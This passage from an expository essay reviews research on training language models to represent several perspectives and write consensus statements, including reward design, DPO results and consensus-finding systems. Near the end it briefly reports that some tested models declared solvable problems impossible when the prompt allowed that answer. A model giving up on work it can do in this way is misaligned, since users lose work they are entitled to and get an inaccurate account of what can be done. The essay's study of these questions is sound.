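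Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did change what models give unasked. They used ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with relevant values, rights and duties, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. After removing near-duplicates, they had about 30,800 situations with at least five distinct perspectives each. They trained small models to write a block of perspectives followed by a summary, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The reward had three parts:

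- **Coverage, up to 1.5.** This depends on the share of the reference perspectives that appear in the answer. A small text model judges similarity, and each reference can match only one of the answer's perspectives.
- **Uniqueness, up to 0.3.** This depends on the share of the answer's perspectives that differ from one another.
- **Format, up to 0.2.** This rewards the required layout.

Without the uniqueness reward, a 3-billion-parameter model covered about as many perspectives but repeated itself more, and its answers kept getting longer. Weighting uniqueness as heavily as coverage reduced repetition a little further but lowered coverage by about 10 points.

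The table compares trained models, which were not asked for several views, with models that were asked. The first score is the average probability, as estimated by a separate language model, that an answer expresses a reference perspective. The second score comes from a version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that uses a language model instead of human raters.

| Model | Own test: asked for several views | Own test: trained | Outside benchmark: asked | Outside benchmark: trained |
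|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 34.0 | – | 0.421 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

On the paper's own test, even the smallest trained model outscored GPT-5.4. This test favours the trained models because they were trained on perspectives from the same dataset and in the same style. On the outside benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored highest, and the trained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored well below GPT-OSS. Training still improved all four small models on that benchmark, so they had learned more than the style of one dataset.

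The change in default behaviour is the most relevant result here. When prompts did not ask for several views, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.6 before training and 46.7 after. Reinforcement learning can evidently replace one kind of default answer with another when the new kind earns more reward.

However, the reward used here favours listing. Suppose the references for the high street are clean air, safety, disabled access, trade and parking. An answer that lists all five can earn the full 2.0. An answer that gives only a compromise, the timed closure, can match at most one reference, so it earns at most 1.1 (0.6 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for format). In a GRPO group with seven full lists and one such compromise, the compromise would have an advantage of about −2.6, so training would make it less likely. Adding the compromise to a full list as a sixth entry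 would not change the reward.

The model writes the block of perspectives before the summary, so the block works a little like a chain of thought. The summaries covered more views as training went on, although almost all of the reward came from the block. This suggests that rewarding balanced intermediate text can improve the text that follows. Fu and colleagues did not train a version that wrote the summary directly, so the benefit of writing the perspectives first is unknown.

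### Two traits in one sentence

A developer might hope to teach synthesis with ordinary comparisons that pair each compromise with a one-sided answer. Mahesh (2025) tested a much simpler version in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The engineer was" with at least one word from a list of ten "agentic" traits, such as "confident", and at least one from a list of ten "communal" traits, such as "caring". The aim was to avoid gender stereotypes about occupations.

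Mahesh trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 750 sentences that contained both traits. DPO used 750 pairs in which the preferred sentence contained both and the rejected one did not.

| Traits in the sentence | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Agentic only | 0.01% | 18.4% |
| Communal only | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Neither | 0.03% | 66.3% |

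In one pair, the preferred sentence described someone as ambitious and caring, and the rejected one described someone as ambitious and driven. The sentences differ in the word "caring", so the pair trains the model to use communal words. A pair with a purely communal rejected sentence would train it to use agentic words, such as "ambitious". A reward of one point for each kind of word fits all such pairs, because sentences with both kinds score 2 and sentences with one kind score 1. The model can therefore reduce its loss by using each kind more often independently, without learning that they belong together.

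About 22.9% of the DPO model's sentences contained an agentic word and 15.4% a communal one. If the two occurred independently, 3.5% of sentences would have contained both, and the actual figure was only one percentage point higher.

The DPO loss also helps explain the large share of sentences with neither trait. It falls even if both sentences in a pair become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability can then go to neutral sentences, which the pairs, as Mahesh describes them, did not include.

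Mahesh's conclusion that preference learning cannot teach such combinations goes too far. With his λ of 0.1, a reward of one point per trait would multiply the odds of each trait by about 22,000 at the optimum, so nearly every sentence would contain both traits. The trained model ended far from that optimum. He ran DPO at a quarter of the learning rate he used for supervised fine-tuning, without a supervised stage first to make the wanted sentences more common. A different setup might have done much better.

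The task is also narrow, since it covers 20 occupations and success means using words from two lists. The supervised examples came from 18 templates that showed the model exactly how to combine the words, but nobody can write a template that would reconcile two camps on any topic. The traits in "confident and caring" also do not compete, so combining them is not a compromise.

One lesson probably carries over. If annotators prefer the timed closure to A because it mentions access, and to B because it mentions clean air, DPO could teach a model to write "The city should balance clean air and access," which mentions both without resolving the conflict between them. Training the model on examples of complete compromises before the comparisons would make it more likely to start from whole plans.

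### Whether the target or the capacity is missing

These results suggest that models fail to reconcile views because ordinary training doesn't reward them for it. The best evidence comes from Bakker and colleagues, who varied both training and model size. They compared the 70-billion-parameter model with a 1.4-billion-parameter one, using the average agreement in each group.

| Comparison | How often groups preferred the first model |
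|---|---|
| Prompted 70 billion against prompted 1.4 billion | 85% |
| Trained 70 billion against trained 1.4 billion | 59% |
| Trained 1.4 billion against prompted 70 billion | 76% |

Training for agreement more than made up for a fiftyfold difference in size and greatly reduced the larger model's lead. Tessler and colleagues likewise found evidence that their fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model.

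The opposing argument is that only a capable model can make use of such a target. The small model in the table learned from statements that the large one wrote, and Bakker and colleagues suspect that it would have needed more data without them. The small models of Fu and colleagues also had good answers to learn from, because they began by imitating a 14-billion-parameter model.

Selection also requires a good candidate to select. If the model rarely writes a workable timed closure, a batch of 16 candidates will seldom contain one, as with the groups of answers in GRPO. A better reward model does not help when the batch has none, but greater scale or a chain of thought might help the model write one.

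The prompted models were also weak baselines. The Chinchilla model that received only a prompt had no post-training, so it had never learned to follow instructions. A current assistant asked for a compromise might easily beat the trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. GPT-5.4 led on the outside coverage benchmark, so small trained models may not stay ahead.

The capacity argument therefore explains how a model can produce good candidates, and the target explains why it would favour them. The experiments give good evidence that the target matters when model size is fixed. They do not show that the right target is all a current large model lacks, because in none of them did people with opposing views rate statements written by such a model.

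These experiments provide even less evidence about reasoning, since none compares the same training with and without a chain of thought. However, the DeepMind systems carry out a process similar to reasoning outside the model. They draft 16 statements, predict how each person will react and keep the best, and the Habermas Machine also revises after criticism. A reasoning model could attempt these steps in its chain of thought, but it would have to rely on its own guesses about the two camps, whereas the DeepMind reward models learned from real participants' ratings.

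### Disagreements that have no synthesis

Some disagreements may have no answer that both camps can accept, in which case no target can reward one. The full system of Bakker and colleagues failed to win everyone's agreement on 59% of the divided questions, even though the groups had at most five members and the researchers had removed questions likely to attract extreme views. Some of these failures must be due to the writing, so 59% is not the share of conflicts that cannot be reconciled.

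A reward for acceptance can do harm in such cases. Suppose three people think that hitting a pet is never acceptable and two think that it sometimes is. Each camp rates its own answer 7 and the other's 1, and both rate "only in emergencies" 2. A fourth statement says that owners should treat their pets with care and teach them good behaviour, and everyone rates it 5. It has the highest mean, 5 against 4.6 for the majority's answer, and the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues' system would select it, which would hide the conflict because the statement doesn't answer the question. The simulated election in the Habermas Machine would select the majority's answer by three votes to two, overruling the minority.

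*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández (2025), who argues that the target, the training data and the method of aggregation all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. It also cites Volpe (2025), who objects that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want discussion to be organised around reaching consensus. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a generated statement as unanimous and use it to justify a decision that the minority opposes.

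Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. This answers the charge that the machine must hide conflict. But a good list of opinions can then also earn a high endorsement score, so the score alone is not evidence of synthesis.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) develops this reply. It defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply, and suggests that a mediator can clarify the remaining differences before a vote or negotiation. Another option is to replace the single statement with a set. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing statements that represent opinions in proportion. For the high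 street, a set of five might contain three statements for closure and two against.

A developer could combine these approaches by training a model to offer a synthesis where one exists and a list where none does. To tell the cases apart, the training would need both a minimum predicted rating from each camp and a check that the statement answers the question, such as whether an owner may hit the pet or at what hours cars may use the street. With the rating alone, the bland statement about pets would pass at any threshold up to 5. The training would also have to penalise giving up too early, because the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested sometimes declared solvable problems impossible when the prompt allowed that answer.
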